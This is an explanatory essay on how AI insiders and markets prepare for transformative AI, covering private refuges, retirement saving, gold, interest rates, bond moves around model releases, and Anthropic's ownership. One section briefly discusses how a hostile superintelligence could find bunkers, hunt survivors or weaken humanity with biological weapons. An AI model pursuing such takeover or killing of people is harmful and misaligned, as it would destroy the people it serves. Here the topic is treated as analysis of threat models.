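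These rankings score New Zealand as a whole country, with its farms, ports, hospitals and government, so they don't show that buying land there would protect a foreigner. A foreign owner would rely on New Zealanders to let them in and share what they had. In March 2020 New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents, so a passport like Thiel's may be more useful than land. A refuge doesn't have to be remote if a government can control who enters. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study that found China as well as Western Australia to be successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19.

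A refuge from unrest after mass job loss would need the least engineering, because it wouldn't have to block radiation and the owner could simply go somewhere else. A second home in a calm country would be enough for as long as that country stayed calm. But unemployment caused by AI might last for decades, and few owners would want to live behind a gate for that long. They would also still need an income and owe any taxes that an angry electorate voted for.

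### The people a refuge depends on

Scholars who write about refuges mostly want to save humanity rather than a refuge's owner. Hanson assumes that about 100 survivors living close together could keep the species going, since groups of about 70 seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. The survivors could not run an industrial society and might have to begin again as hunter-gatherers, reaching today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Jebari (2015), in *Existential risks*, proposes underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and continuously occupied. Their occupants would already be inside when a catastrophe began, whereas the owner of a private compound that stands empty for most of the year would have to reach it in time.

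Beckstead doubts that special refuges would add much to humanity's chances of survival. Many catastrophes are too small to require them, because plenty of people would survive anyway, including submarine crews and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. This objection does not apply to private owners, who want to protect themselves and their families, and private refuges are most useful in these smaller disasters. His other doubt, that some catastrophes are too large for any refuge, applies equally to private ones.

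A private compound also needs staff. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or four guards working 42 hours each. A family of five with two such guard posts, two technicians, a doctor and a pilot would have 12 employees. If each employee brings three relatives, the refuge has to house 53 people. In a shelter the size of the one on Kauai, they would have under 9 square metres each, including the kitchen and storerooms. If the relatives have to stay outside, the staff have a strong reason to go home, and the pilot may not fly the family to the refuge.

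Expensive shelters make some allowance for this. BBC Science Focus' *Here are the new luxury (and very weird) doomsday bunkers* mentions areas where staff can stay. But housing staff doesn't ensure their loyalty, which is what Rushkoff's billionaires were worried about. Hanson explains why they were right to worry. People cooperate today partly because others will remember if they don't, and that matters less when the future is in doubt. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe might take one to stay alive. A guard who has a gun and the keys to the food has a similar reason to betray the owner once his wages no longer buy anything. The Independent concludes that stockpiled weapons may hold off intruders for a while, but an owner will eventually need either guards or a community.

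### A hostile AI in control

None of these preparations would be much use against a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead. Beckstead groups runaway AI with alien invasion, as a hostile force that could easily destroy any survivors. An Effective Altruism Forum writer who uses the name A. Nobody adds that people in a bunker survive other disasters by waiting, but the AI would still be in control when the food ran out. It could also easily find the shelter through permits, invoices, delivery records and the phones of everyone who worked on it.

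A. Nobody goes further and claims that a rational AI would hunt down every last person to remove even the smallest risk to itself. That is less convincing, because the hunt would take resources that the AI might have better uses for. But an indifferent AI could be just as deadly if it took over the farmland or changed the atmosphere for its own purposes. A refuge might make a difference against a weaker system that could not be sure of winning. Snyder-Beattie mentions that an AI might gamble on weakening humanity with biological weapons and then attacking again. He thinks good defences could make such weapons less appealing to it. Those defences would have to protect whole populations, and a few hundred private shelters would hardly affect the AI's chances.

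Defenders of a bunker can reply that it was meant to protect its occupants from other people, not from the AI. Before or around the arrival of AGI, governments could compete for the technology and its makers could become targets. Sutskever reportedly wanted a bunker for this kind of reason. The reply makes sense, although a bunker would be better at stopping a mob or a small raid than a government, whose soldiers could wait outside until the food ran out. Above all, a shelter for the transition is only useful if people can live in the world that follows.

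This affects what an observer can infer from a purchase. Suppose two founders are considering the same refuge, which would save its owner in half of the survivable disasters that would otherwise kill them. The first founder puts the chance of human extinction at 50% and the chance of such a disaster at 2%. The second puts them at 1% and 10%. The refuge raises the first founder's chance of survival by one percentage point and the second's by five, so it is worth far more to the founder who thinks extinction is much less likely.

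The two fears often go together, and a person who expects extinction may also expect several violent years first. Buying a refuge therefore doesn't show that the owner has dismissed the worst case. But if AI was the reason at all, the purchase fits fear of a survivable disruption better than an expectation of extinction.

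## Are insiders changing how they save, and do market prices show it?

Few AI researchers could afford a staffed compound, but anyone with a salary can change how much they save. A pension is only worth having if its owner lives to collect it and money still buys things by then, so someone who seriously doubts either condition has a reason to stop paying in.

Nate Soares has stopped adding to his retirement savings, and he has said why. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that a superintelligent AI built with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he told a podcast he still has a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account with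 tax breaks, from his time at Google, but hasn't put money into it for ten years. When the host asked whether he thought it more likely than not that humans would be gone in a decade, he said that was how it looked to him.

This is first-hand testimony, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. But MIRI doesn't build frontier models, so Soares barely counts as an insider. He also stopped contributing around 2016, when no AI could write a coherent page. His decision shows how long he has held his view of superintelligence, but it isn't evidence of what people testing unreleased models have seen.

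Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes several milder cases. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and began advising Elon Musk's company xAI soon afterwards, was not paying into a 401(k) either. He thought the long-run risk of catastrophe was substantial and wanted money he could reach quickly in case of an AI-enabled war or some other disaster. He was avoiding locked-up savings rather than saving altogether. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon were taking an extra, very expensive holiday. They had also decided against a college fund for their children, then aged 8 and 6, because they didn't expect the children to go to college. Joshua Clymer had left Columbia University halfway through his degree to work on AI safety while the job still existed. Everyone Marketplace interviewed who expected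 an AI revolution admitted they might be wrong.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*. A reader replied that they did pay into theirs. Another reply argued that American retirement accounts are easier to access than they sound, since savers can often withdraw their own contributions from some types without paying tax. That weakens Hendrycks's reason for avoiding them but doesn't affect Soares's.

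Some insiders also declined to save for retirement when they feared nuclear war. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation around 1960. He and a colleague, Alain Enthoven, both in their late twenties, turned down RAND's extremely generous retirement plan because neither believed he would live to collect it. Ellsberg had seen secret Air Force estimates of Soviet strength, which turned out to be far too high. He died in 2023, aged 92. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't prove that one was unlikely, but his case shows that a sincere, well-placed insider can still be working from bad information.

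None of these people was building a frontier model at an AI company when they spoke, and a handful of interviews can't show how common the behaviour is. Better evidence may be available in the public reports that American employers file each year on their retirement plans, which include the number of participants and the total that employees contributed. Someone could use these reports to compare AI companies with other technology firms that pay similar salaries, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

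### Saving more for the same reason

Other people who expect transformative AI conclude the opposite and want to build up capital while they can still earn money from their work. Qureshi makes this point about AI researchers when introducing an interview with a writer who has talked to many of them. One of their motives, Qureshi says, is to secure their own future in case a "permanent underclass" forms, made up of people who own little when labour loses its value and can never catch up.

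Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the world would be much worse if people who happened to hold shares or land before AGI ended up dramatically richer than everyone else. He was urging governments to prevent this, but a listener who doubted that they would act could easily take his remark as investment advice. Patel added the usual condition that these owners would get richer only if today's legal and financial institutions survive.

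Annapurna (2026) asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect superintelligence soon, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two people to reply argued against stopping. One said the prospect of a permanent underclass gives people a reason to avoid falling into it, not to save less. The other was being more careful with money than before, and pointed out that someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the remaining 20%.

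There is also an optimistic case for not saving. Pujol (2026), in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite*, contrasts Soares with Musk, who advised people in January 2026 not to worry about retirement. Musk expects AI and robots to produce so much that savings won't matter.

A simple example shows how expecting transformative AI can lead to either behaviour. Suppose a researcher earns $100,000 now and may live through one later period of the same length. Savings earn no interest, and each doubling of spending adds the same amount to wellbeing. The researcher saves until an extra dollar would add as much to wellbeing later as it would now, after allowing for the chance of dying before then.

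| What the researcher expects later | Later income | Saved now |
|---|---|---|
| No great change | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Abundance | $300,000 | Nothing, and would like to borrow |
| Certain extinction | None | Nothing, and would like to borrow |
| Certain displacement | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Even odds of extinction or displacement | $20,000, if alive | $20,000 |

In the last row, the researcher spends $80,000 now and would have $40,000 to spend later. An extra dollar would do twice as much good later, when spending is lower, but the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that extinction will come first. The researcher still saves more than someone who expects nothing to change.

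A draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, suggests a simple rule of thumb, which is to multiply what you would otherwise save by the probability that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire. With a 40% chance of no transformative AI, a person who would normally save $20,000 a year would save $8,000. The rule assumes that money is useless in every future where transformative AI arrives before retirement. The researcher in the last row is sure that it will arrive, so under the rule they would save nothing, even though they would need the money if they were displaced.

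### Gold and farmland

There is very little evidence that insiders are hoarding gold. The subheading of Harrison Dupré's article mentions "guns, gold, and bunkers galore", but the gold is Sam Altman's, from his 2016 list, and he didn't say how much he had. Other insiders could own a lot of gold without anyone knowing, because no public register lists gold bars, but that possibility isn't evidence that they do.

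The rise in the gold price isn't evidence of hoarding either. Gold rose from about $1,800 an ounce at the end of 2022 to more than $4,000 in October 2025, during the AI boom. Central banks bought over 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because Western governments had frozen Russia's foreign reserves and gold held at home is hard to freeze. Inflation, wars and expected interest rate cuts added to demand. If 1,000 AI insiders had each bought $1 million of gold at the October 2025 price, they would have bought less than eight tonnes in total, too little to detect in the price.

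By 2021 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had become the largest private owner of farmland in the United States, with roughly 240,000 acres. He said that his investment group had chosen the land, and he bought it before ChatGPT existed. Land prices also depend on crop prices, subsidies, interest rates and nearby building. AI affects some land prices directly because data centres need sites with power, but a price rise near a new data centre results from the industry's construction plans rather than fear of AI.

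Economic theory gives some support for owning scarce things. If AI makes labour abundant, things that more labour can't produce should become more valuable relative to everything else. The standard examples are land in good places, mineral deposits, and goods that people want because few can have them, such as a house on a particular beach. Douglas instead expects computing power to become the most valuable resource, followed by energy. But people can build more chips and power stations, so computing power and energy may be scarce only until supply catches up.

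Gold fits the theory less well than its reputation suggests. Mines add a bit under 2% to the world's stock each year, and robots might raise that by making poorer deposits worth mining. Most of gold's value also depends on people continuing to want it as a store of wealth. Farmland has a problem too, because AI might help grow more food on fewer acres. Land in a city or beside a river could then hold its value much better than a wheat field.

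Even an asset that stays scarce can be a bad purchase if interest rates rise. Suppose an acre earns $200 a year in rent, rent grows 1% a year, and investors require a 4% return. The acre is worth about $200 / (0.04 − 0.01) = $6,667. If AI raises expected rent growth to 5% but the required return to 10%, the value falls to $200 / (0.10 − 0.05) = $4,000. Someone who bought at the earlier price has lost 40% of it, even though rent is expected to grow five times as fast. Anyone buying land because of AI therefore needs a view on interest rates as well.

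### Why boom and doom should both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that expecting either rapid growth or extinction should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. The reasoning starts with one person deciding whether to lend a dollar. If they lend it, they give up the enjoyment of spending it today but can spend it, plus interest, later if they are alive. They keep lending until the last dollar lent gives as much expected enjoyment later as it would if spent now. Economists call this balance the Euler equation.

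A lender who expects to be far richer in ten years will get little benefit from an extra dollar then, so they want more interest before giving one up now. Would-be borrowers who expect to be richer are also keener to spend some of that money early. With fewer willing lenders and more borrowers, the interest rate rises until the amount people want to lend matches the amount people want to borrow. Expecting to die before a loan is due has the same effect, because it also gives people less reason to lend and more reason to borrow.

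A common approximation puts this in a formula:

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1.8%, no risk of extinction and γ equal to 1, the rate is 2.8%. If everyone came to share a milder version of Soares's view, a 50% chance of extinction within ten years (about 6.7% a year), the rate would be 1 + 6.7 + 1.8 = 9.5%. If they instead saw no danger but expected growth of 8.5% a year, the rate would also be 1 + 8.5 = 9.5%. We therefore couldn't tell from a high rate which of the two futures investors expected.

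Actual long-term real rates are far below 9.5%. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues suggested that investors might be right that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or that markets might be badly underestimating how soon it will come. A thirty-year inflation-protected US government bond paid slightly less than inflation at the end of 2021 and roughly 2.6% above it at the end of 2025. Most of that increase came during 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation and before AI had much public attention. The 2025 figure is close to the 2.8% in the example without AI, although that benchmark depends on how impatient people are assumed to be.

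Low yields are weaker evidence against transformative AI than they first appear, because a moderate probability of it barely raises them. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of 8.5% growth for thirty years and a 90% chance of ordinary growth. The thirty-year yield rises only from 2.8% to about 3.1%. With even odds it reaches 4.7%, well short of the midpoint between the yield with no chance of a boom and the yield with a certain one. This is because a bond's payout is most useful to its owner if there is no boom, so that possibility has more influence on what people will pay for the bond. Yields near 2.6% make it unlikely that investors in general are confident of a boom, but they could still see a 10% chance of one.

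The theory itself is also disputed. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that growth can take different forms. People may get more of the goods they already have, which makes each extra dollar less useful, or they may get new goods that no money can buy today. Someone who thinks AI will produce a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to life has an excellent reason to save for it. The historical evidence is also unsettled. Chow and colleagues find that countries with higher expected growth have had higher real rates, while several earlier studies using other measures found a weak or negative relationship.

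### A race to be rich in time

The standard argument is that people who expect a boom want to save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models what happens if they expect wealth to decide who controls the AI that replaces them. In the model, AI takes over all human work on the day transformative AI arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls it. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth relative to the average, raised to a power λ. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than the rest gets 10% more AI labour. If λ is 2, it gets 21% more, and if λ is 0, wealth makes no difference.

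Every household then has a reason to build more wealth than the others before transformative AI arrives. When they all save more, they all give up spending for no relative gain. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off. The extra capital does make the economy more productive, and in the forum version of the paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, he notes that this would eventually raise consumption even if transformative AI never came.

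So much extra saving would normally push interest rates down. In Maresca's model they go up, because only capital, such as a stake in a factory, counts towards a household's share of AI labour, and bonds don't. If a dollar of capital earns 3 cents in a year and also brings a chance at AI labour worth 7 cents, nobody would hold a bond that paid less than 10%.

Maresca ran the model with two sets of forecasts for when transformative AI will arrive, one based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions.

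| Forecast and assumption | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, no race (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra, race (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus, no race (λ = 0) | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus, race (λ = 1) | 16.34% | 12.47% |

Making wealth matter even more adds little. With λ at 4, the one-year rate under the Metaculus forecast is 18.51%. The size of all these results depends on strong assumptions. The model gives every household the same starting wealth and the same beliefs about AI, and it assumes that productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and stays there. Households in the race begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, whereas the United States saves less than a fifth. Maresca calls those savings rates extreme and thinks real-world frictions would moderate them. He also accepts that the average household probably doesn't share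 the forecasters' expectations.

Actual rates show no such race across the whole economy. A few thousand people could still be racing each other, and Qureshi's researchers, who worry about a permanent underclass, sound as though they might be. The model gives them a reason to save that the usual argument about boom and doom lacks, but it doesn't show that they are right about how a society would divide the proceeds. If a government taxed AI profits and paid out the revenue equally, λ would fall close to zero.

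### Bond yields around model releases

The general level of interest rates depends on too many things for anyone to isolate the effect of AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at how US government bond yields moved when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released new AI models. Their first version covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024, and a July 2026 update extended this to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

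Long-term yields fell around the releases, whereas the boom-and-doom argument implies they should have risen if the releases made transformative AI seem closer. At some maturities, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and they were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed the same pattern. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so investors were paying more for safe long-term assets. MIT Sloan's summary of the research incorrectly states that bond prices fell.

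Yields move for many reasons, and thirty dates is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the result. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around them. Over a window of 15 trading days either side of each date, movements as large as those around the actual releases occurred about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

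Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about the pace of AI from bad. For 17 of the releases, Metaculus users moved their median date for general AI closer, and for the other 13 they moved it further away. Yields fell clearly around the first group and did not change significantly around the second. This is the best reason to think that the declines are related to AI. The direction of the pattern did not change when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three releases, or when they controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

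It is much less clear what investors were thinking. In the simplest model, where one typical investor stands for everyone, lower yields mean lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over thirty releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points off growth or 2.9 points off the yearly chance. It would be strange if faster-than-expected AI progress made investors expect that much less growth or think extreme outcomes that much less likely.

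Most of the other explanations concern who gains from AI and who buys bonds. In a second model, from 2026, Maresca shows that AI can raise growth and lower interest rates together if the gains go to people who own shares while bond buyers expect to be displaced and save against the lost income. The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes rich people richer and that they save much of the gain, which pushes rates down. The bond manager PIMCO also thinks AI may lower real rates for a time, because people save more as a precaution and expect public finances to improve.

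*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a 2026 essay by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, explains AI's effect on Treasury yields entirely through public finances. If AI raises growth, the government collects more tax, its debt becomes safer, and investors accept a lower yield. The price of insurance against a US government default should then have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it mostly didn't move. That counts against the explanation, although AI news might change the risk in long-term bonds without making a default in the next five years less likely.

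In a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that owns them, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This would make sense if investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains and open ones to spread them. However, Andrews and Farboodi got similar overall results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open in those years.

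There are two other reasons for caution. The S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, whose chips most AI labs use, showed little unusual movement around the same releases, and it's odd for AI news to move government bonds but not Nvidia's shares. Also, thirty lasting falls of a tenth of a percentage point each would have lowered long-term yields by three points, but the ten-year yield rose from about 3.7% when ChatGPT came out to slightly above 4% at the end of 2025. Either the effect fades after a couple of months, or something else pushed yields up by more than AI pulled them down.

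Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The split between good and bad news supports a more cautious claim, that AI progress has some effect on demand for safe assets. It doesn't show which future investors are preparing for, because the same news about AI can move rates in either direction, depending on who owns the bonds and who gets the gains.

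### Why insiders might not show up in prices

Investors in general set all of these prices, and AI insiders are a tiny part of the market. Suppose 10,000 insiders each stopped contributing the 2026 maximum of $24,500 to their 401(k)s. That would remove $245 million a year from savings, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the around $30 trillion of US government debt that investors hold. Insiders also disagree about what to do. Those who save less push rates up slightly and those who save more mostly push them down, so the effects of even a much larger group could partly cancel out.

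A few confident investors who can borrow can sometimes move a price by betting heavily, but betting on higher interest rates is unattractive to someone who expects either extinction or a boom. The usual method is to borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back more cheaply once yields have risen. Someone who expects extinction benefits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the profit. Someone who expects a boom may profit, but at a time when they are already rich and the money matters least. Both have to pay interest to the bonds' owners, and they lose money if yields fall, as they did around many of the releases.

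A person who expects extinction would more naturally borrow and spend, but banks limit this because they lend against income and property and want regular repayments from the start. A large fixed-rate mortgage is about as close as a private individual can get, and a researcher with one looks like any other homeowner. Insiders who expect a boom don't need the bond market, since many already own shares in their employer and can keep them.

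## Do people hold stakes in AI labs as insurance?

At the end of September 2026, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owned about 240 million shares. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued a typical holding at roughly $14 billion, based on the price private investors paid a few months earlier. A stake that size would protect its owner against almost any loss of wages. But the founders got most of their shares for starting the company, and would own them even if they had never thought about AI displacing workers.

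### Pay, profit, influence and insurance

People may hold a stake in an AI lab because they received it as pay, expect to profit, want influence over the company, or want insurance against being displaced by AI. These reasons often overlap. A researcher might accept shares in place of a higher salary, keep them because the price is rising, and later find it reassuring that the shares should still be worth something once AI can do research.

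What owners do once they are free to sell is better evidence of motive than the holding itself.

| Reason | Likely behaviour once free to sell | Other evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Sells a good part soon, for a house, taxes or a broader portfolio | Got the shares from an employer and never bought more |
| Profit | Sells when the price looks too high | Moves money between AI and other investments as prices change |
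| Influence | Keeps whatever carries votes or access, and can part with the rest | Asks for a board seat, or gives up the profits |
| Insurance | Keeps some AI shares even when they look expensive, preferably in several companies | Owns more if wages are the main income, and less if a government promises to share AI's gains |

Profit and insurance are the hardest motives to tell apart, because both lead people to buy AI shares ahead of a boom. They lead to different choices when the shares lose money on average. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth $400 if displacement happens, which has a 10% chance, and $50 otherwise. Its average value is 0.1 × $400 + 0.9 × $50 = $85, so someone who only wants a profit won't buy it, but someone who wants insurance against displacement might.

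Someone whose wages would collapse might buy anyway. If a dollar does them three times as much good after displacement, the share scores 3 × 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 50 = 165, while $100 in cash scores 3 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 120. The clearest sign of an insurance motive would therefore be an owner who says that AI shares are overpriced and keeps them anyway. Few insiders, if any, have said that in public.

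### Chen's households and founders

If many people wanted this kind of insurance, they would push up the price of AI shares. The paper *Hedging the Singularity*, which AI agents wrote to Andrew Chen's specification, estimates the size of this effect.

The model has two groups. A typical household represents ordinary investors, who can trade any listed share. The AI owners hold founder stakes, shares in companies that have not yet gone public, and claims on AI companies that may not exist yet, none of which the household can buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", which in this paper means a sudden jump in AI productivity. If one happens, the economy grows, but the AI owners take so much of the gain that the household ends up poorer.

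The household's best insurance would be a share of what the AI owners have, because they gain at the household's expense. It can't buy that, so it buys listed AI shares, whose dividends more than triple in a singularity under the numbers given earlier. Chen argues that this demand raises the price of those shares, and that most of the increase would disappear if everyone could buy founders' stakes.

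The table gives prices as multiples of yearly dividends. The first row follows from the model's pricing formula, and the others are the paper's own results.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | None | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | None | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | None | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
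| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% chance of a singularity can double the price of AI shares because two multipliers apply at once. In a singularity, AI dividends grow by a factor of 3.2, and each dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household, which is now a quarter poorer. An AI share's payout that year is therefore worth about ten times as much to the household as an ordinary payout. Weighting a 99% chance of an ordinary year and a 1% chance of a singularity gives 0.99 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, a 9% increase in what next year's payout is worth to the household. For other shares, the increase is about 3%.

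These increases compound because a singularity can happen in any later year. If AI shares kept their 9% advantage forever, they would trade at about 76 times dividends. The paper's exact calculation gives only 26.5 times, because the advantage shrinks with each singularity. The first more than doubles AI companies' share of all dividends, but the second raises it only from 32% to about 46%.

Extinction weakens the hedge because nobody collects dividends afterwards. If one singularity in five causes extinction, a 1% chance of a singularity includes only a 0.8% chance of one in which AI shares pay dividends. The price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends, or by 23%, while other shares fall by 10%. AI shares lose more because more of their price came from the possibility of a singularity. The ratio between the two valuations drops to 1.7, the same as with a 0.8% chance of a singularity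 and no extinction.

Sharing the gains would also weaken the hedge. Suppose the government takes 30% of the AI owners' consumption after a singularity, wastes 15% of what it takes, and gives the rest to the household. Under the model's standard numbers, if the household starts with 70% of all consumption, it would end up about 10% richer than before instead of 25% poorer. AI shares would still pay well, but the household would need the money less.

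### How well the model fits real prices

The paper presents its fit with the stock market as only broadly suggestive. Since 2015 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500, which is within the model's range of 1.3 to 2 for a yearly singularity chance between 0.5% and 1%. But the Nasdaq includes many companies that have little to do with AI, and the S&P 500 includes the largest AI companies. Some of the gap also reflects faster growth in profits, which would raise share prices even if nobody wanted insurance.

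The model can't separate those explanations, because it gives AI companies and others the same growth in every year without a singularity. If real investors expect AI companies to earn more in ordinary years, that optimism would appear in the model as demand for insurance. Dividends are also a poor guide to the value of technology companies, many of which pay very little and buy back their own shares instead. The S&P 500 has recently traded at around 80 times its dividends, far above anything in the table, so only the ratios are worth comparing with real prices.

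The results also change a lot with the assumptions. In the paper's larger singularity, the economy grows tenfold and the household's consumption halves. If the yearly chance of this is even 0.5%, the household would want more AI shares at any finite price. This scenario isn't a forecast, but it shows how much the figure of 26.5 depends on displacement being fairly mild.

Andrews and Farboodi's study of AI model releases provides some evidence against Chen's model. Under that model, a release that brings displacement closer should make AI shares rise relative to others, yet Nvidia and the S&P 500 both showed little unusual movement. The way Chen's paper was produced is another reason for caution. Its testing agents twice found made-up data in the opening figure, and Chen corrected some remaining errors by hand and warns that a separate result, on when households would block AI, is wrong as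 written. The valuation results don't depend on that result, and the pricing formula reproduces the figures in the table.

Even if the model is right about ordinary investors, it doesn't explain why founders hold their shares. In the model, AI owners don't need insurance against displacement because displacement makes them richer. Lab employees fall somewhere between the two groups, since they have wages to lose but also a stake that could replace that income.

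### Investors who have given their reasons

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and had earlier invested in DeepMind, now Google's AI lab. He has spent years warning that AI could destroy humanity. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that he had invested in AI companies to push them towards safety from the inside, and that he thought he had failed. Admitting failure does him no credit, which makes it more believable that he invested for influence. He may also have wanted to profit, and his shares in Anthropic have become extremely valuable.

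Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was another early investor in Anthropic and sat in on its board meetings without a vote. He told The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety, not racing" (Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). A spokesman for the couple said that in early 2025 they had moved the whole stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, but he did not name the nonprofit.

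The transfer is stronger evidence than the statement, because the couple gave up shares that would now be worth billions. That is hard to reconcile with holding the stake for profit, and a stake they no longer own can't insure them. But their Facebook fortune already gave them more protection against lost wages than anyone could use, so their choice is weak evidence of what a person without such a fortune would do.

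Smaller investors have also bought shares for influence. When the bankruptcy estate of FTX sold $884 million of Anthropic shares, three impact investors, who want social benefits as well as a return, together bought $7.5 million, less than 1% of the sale. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* quotes one of them, Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network, as being "under no illusions" about how much influence the shares would give them.

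Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has given a plainer reason for investing, which is that he claims he can make a profit. He named his fund Situational Awareness, after his widely read series of essays predicting AGI by about 2027. In 2025 he told The Wall Street Journal that the fund would understand the situation far better than people who manage money in New York. He reportedly put nearly all his own wealth into the fund, as someone seeking insurance might, but he has sold it to clients by claiming to forecast better than other investors.

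A fund of this kind can also be unreliable insurance. According to a headline shown alongside 李's *IPO前再套现*, a Chinese report on OpenAI share sales, an all-AI fund run by a former OpenAI employee went from a 439% gain for the year to urgently seeking money in July 2026. The headline doesn't name the former employee, so the fund may not be Aschenbrenner's. An investor who has to sell during a bad month may have no stake left when displacement arrives.

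The best evidence of an insurance motive is secondhand and concerns employees. Qureshi mentions AI researchers who fear a "permanent underclass" but doesn't say how many think this way or whether they prefer their employer's shares to other investments.

Some employees have given reasons other than insurance for joining a lab. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a lunch during his months there in 2022 and 2023 at which somebody said that everyone had come because of the risk to humanity's survival. A teammate answered that some of them just wanted to build cool things. Another time, after the company brought in a sushi chef, a co-founder complained that they weren't there to get rich. Vendrov wrote these scenes from memory years later, and people at work don't always admit to caring about money.

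### What Anthropic's filing shows about ownership

Anthropic's filing for its share sale lets us rule out voting control as the founders' reason for holding most of their shares. According to Anthropic, their 50.1% of the general vote comes from one special share, not their ordinary shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that each founder keeps a say in how the special share votes as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the time of the offering.

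Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely through this voting arrangement. For a founder with 240 million shares, 2% is 4.8 million. The other 98% add nothing to the founder's influence over the controlling vote, so a founder who cared only about influence could sell them or give them away. If a founder keeps 200 million shares once free to sell them, the reason must be something other than influence, such as profit, tax, insurance or not having got round to selling.

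Employees have a similar special class of shares, which lets them vote on a few matters but pays them nothing. Anthropic also issued non-voting ordinary shares, mainly to business partners. Large partners can have a commercial reason to invest. Amazon, for example, also sells Anthropic computing power. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake at $135 billion to $160 billion before the filing.

The filing lists all seven founders as selling stockholders, but Anthropic left the number of shares blank, so a founder who sold 1% to pay a tax bill would look the same as one who sold half. Benjamin Mann, whom many people also call a co-founder, isn't in the ownership table.

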